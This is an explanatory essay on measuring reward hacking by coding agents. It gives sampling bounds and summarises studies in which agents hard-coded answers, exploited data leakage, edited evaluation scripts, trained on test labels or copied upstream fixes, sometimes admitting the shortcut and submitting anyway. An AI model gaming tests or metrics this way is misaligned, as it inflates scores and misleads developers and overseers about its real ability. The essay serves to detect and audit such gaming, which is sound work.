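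If a share *p* of solutions is gamed, a random sample of *n* contains no gamed solution with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean sample is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Solutions read, none gamed | Gaming rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% gaming rate over 250,000 training rollouts gives the model 2,500 chances to learn the trick. Even rarer gaming can spread. *Steering RL Training* measured a rate of 0.09% before training, at which a reader of 300 answers would have had only a 24% chance of seeing at least one case.

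The bound also assumes that readers recognise gaming. If they miss half of it, a clean sample of 300 is still consistent with a gaming rate of up to 2%. Solutions to the same task tend to share shortcuts, so 300 solutions from 300 tasks provide more information than 300 from 40. An estimate of how much rewarded work is gamed should use a sample of rewarded work. If 30% of rollouts pass the tests, a sample of 300 contains about 90 passing ones, and the bound for those is 3.3%.

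Reading only flagged solutions leaves out everything the checks missed. Suppose the checks flag 5% of solutions. Readers find that 60% of the flagged ones are gamed, along with 3 of 300 unflagged ones. The estimated rate is then

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 4.0%.

Nearly a quarter of the gaming comes from solutions that no check flagged.

### Shortcuts in the data

Independent checks can find a lot of gaming in code that looks acceptable. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task built from synthetic data. In each, a shortcut raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. The agents edited one solution file and could score it as often as they liked.

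| Task | Shortcut | Judged as gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a value for records from known sources, such as users | Look up the same source's values in the training data | 82.5% |
| Predict a value for records with near-copies in the training data | Copy the near-copy's value | 72.5% |
| Predict labels that are coin flips | Fit the public labels | 16.3% |

Across all tasks, two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. The rate was 60.2% when the prompt mentioned only the score and 54.0% when it also ruled out leakage, duplication, overlap between sources and other shortcuts. Most of this small drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but it often recorded no experiments.

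A rubric criterion applied to the code could have caught some of these runs. Both judges found gaming in 681 runs, and in 409 of those at least one judge thought the exploit was directly visible in the code. A rule against looking up values by source identifier would probably catch many of the 409. In the coin-flip task, the code showed no sign of gaming in any of the 41 runs that both judges flagged. The evidence was in the rollout, where agents could keep adjusting their solutions to the public score.

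Near-copies are harder to judge, because predicting from the most similar known records is an ordinary technique. Looking up a source's past values is also sensible if future records will come from the same sources. Whether either method is a shortcut depends on the data the program will later run on, which only the hidden set represents. The 60.2% figure is therefore debatable, since the plain prompt didn't tell agents to expect new sources. The judges were also told to count even clean code as gaming if it showed the expected drop on the hidden set. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence because the second prompt named the shortcuts.

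Prasad and colleagues also tried a third judge, GLM-5.2, whose model family had no agent in the study. It classified 59.5% of runs as gaming and agreed with the other two judges on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs. Favouritism towards a judge's own family therefore can't explain the result, but the judges could still share mistakes. People who labelled a small set of mostly difficult runs confirmed the first two judges' shared verdict in only 18 of 23 cases.

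The agents' own explanations can also provide evidence of gaming. In 404 of the 681 runs, the agent described the specific shortcut or questioned its method, then submitted the solution anyway. These explanations take little time to read, but they should not be used to calculate the reward, because a model that loses reward for admitting a shortcut may learn to stop admitting it.

### Reported and trusted metrics

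Agents can also game a metric by changing how it is measured, without changing the solution they submit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve three machine learning programs in folders that also contained the evaluation script. They compared the metric that script reported with a trusted reference. Where they locked the evaluation, the reference came from untouched code outside the folder.

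Agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the ordinary episodes. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised result when the evaluation script was editable, and none did when it was locked. The rate of attempts is weak evidence about current agents because the models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old, and any edit to the script counted as an attempt. The rate was exactly half for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the episodes, so one design may have made all the attempts.

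Comparing the evaluation files would catch these edits, which a criterion that covered only the training code would miss. Recomputing the metric works even if the agent altered something that nobody thought to compare.

A mismatch between the two metrics doesn't prove gaming, however. A control agent that changed nothing still produced a mismatch in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. Atinafu and Cohen therefore treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless they also find that the agent edited the evaluator or read forbidden test data.

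Recomputation also can't detect a program that trained on the test data, since that program does score well on it. When scripted attackers tried both tampering with the evaluation and training on the test data, locking the evaluation stopped the tampering, but training on the test data succeeded every time. Blocking access to the test data as well reduced successful attacks to 0 of 120 for each model, although the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 3%. Among ordinary agents, locking the evaluation increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

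### Memorised verses and a second study

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes gaming that the team came across in a product it was building. The program had to take an error-filled transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identify the verses, and divide the transcript by verse. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built it from scratch in three unattended runs. The score measured error, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

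In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same recordings used to score them, and the failure report printed the expected verse numbers. Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude, but its programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. All six programs used much the same algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases, while Codex ran up to 30 and added them. Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns generaliser and metric-maximiser, and stress that three runs on one task don't establish a lasting trait of either agent.

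A criterion on the code would have caught this easily. Verse numbers have six digits, so a short script could count them, although it would also count a legitimate constant that marks the start of a chapter. The script is less suited to another Codex patch, which fit a single recording by changing how the program divided a transcript when certain words were absent. Catching that patch would require reading the code or testing it on a new recording.

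The second study added held-out recordings, told the agents about them, removed the expected answers from the failure report and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded numbers disappeared. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but the experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered because they were made together, as the paper itself cautions earlier. The runs had to be isolated because a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and an audit's held-out tests need the same isolation.

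| Average error in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, verses only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The full score includes rejecting recordings that aren't recitation, and the held-out set had only two of those. One Codex run accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. That mistake explains most of the apparent overfitting in Codex's programs, whose gap between training and held-out error was 4.5 times Claude's. Without it, the average gaps are about 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, and Codex's programs were better at identifying and dividing verses. An audit should therefore report each part of the score separately, and include held-out performance as well as the drop from training.

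### When held-out data miss the violation

In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, rule-breaking was visible in the code but not in the scores on hidden data. Agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored it on a million flights that no agent had seen. In 10 of 312 runs, the program broke the data rules. Five programs trained on a labelled evaluation file meant only for checking, and the other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were predicting. These runs included the seven highest scores on the hidden flights.

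The extra labelled data probably improved the first group's predictions, so testing on the hidden set showed no failure. Comparing evaluation and hidden scores was also unreliable, because a rule that flagged large gaps would have rejected two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. Instead, the researchers automatically traced the labels and batch statistics through every submitted program, then read each hit. The criterion "trains only on the training file" would have caught the five programs that broke that rule, which an audit based on held-out scores would have ranked at the top.

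### Counting attempts as well as effects

Some gaming has no effect on the reward because the environment blocks it. The adjudication rules in *FrogNano* give each suspicious behaviour two separate labels. It is *present* if the rollout contains enough evidence that the agent did it, and *effective* if it could plausibly have changed the reward. For example, weakening a test file that the grader later overwrites is present but not effective. "Effective" is a judgement about what was possible, since nobody reruns the task without the behaviour to see whether the reward changes.

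Search rules selected 546 of 2,499 rollouts. Three judge models then voted on each selected rollout and confirmed gaming in 31 (5.7%). The judges' instructions are to answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false alarm is worse than an abstention. This caution is sensible, but it makes the count conservative. The count also excludes any gaming in the 1,953 rollouts that the rules didn't select. If people read 300 of those and found no gaming, the 1,953 could still contain about 18 cases, more than half the number confirmed.

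The reported totals need careful reading too. The 31 cases amount to 1.2% of rollouts, but *FrogNano* elsewhere gives the attempt rate as 2.5% and 3.07%. It also states that no attempt was effective, yet its appendix includes a case labelled confirmed and effective. In that case, the agent downloaded the developers' fix for a Django bug from GitHub, submitted essentially the same change and received full reward. No criterion on the finished code could have detected this, as with any copied fix.

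Counting both kinds of gaming helps explain a change between two checkpoints:

| Attempts | Effective gaming | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | Falls | The model games less, or hides it from the audit too |
| Unchanged | Falls | The environment blocks more, but the model still tries |
| Fall | Unchanged | The model has dropped the tricks that fail and kept those that work |
| Rise | Stays at zero | The defences are holding, but the model relies on them more |

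Counting only effective gaming would miss the last case, and the attempts could start to succeed if the developer moved the model to an environment without those defences. Counting only attempts would overstate the damage to the current reward, and the count could fall while the shortcut that adds the most reward survived. In the first row, held-out tests help decide between the two explanations. If gaming had been limiting the model's real ability, its held-out results should move towards those of the model from the gaming-proof environment.
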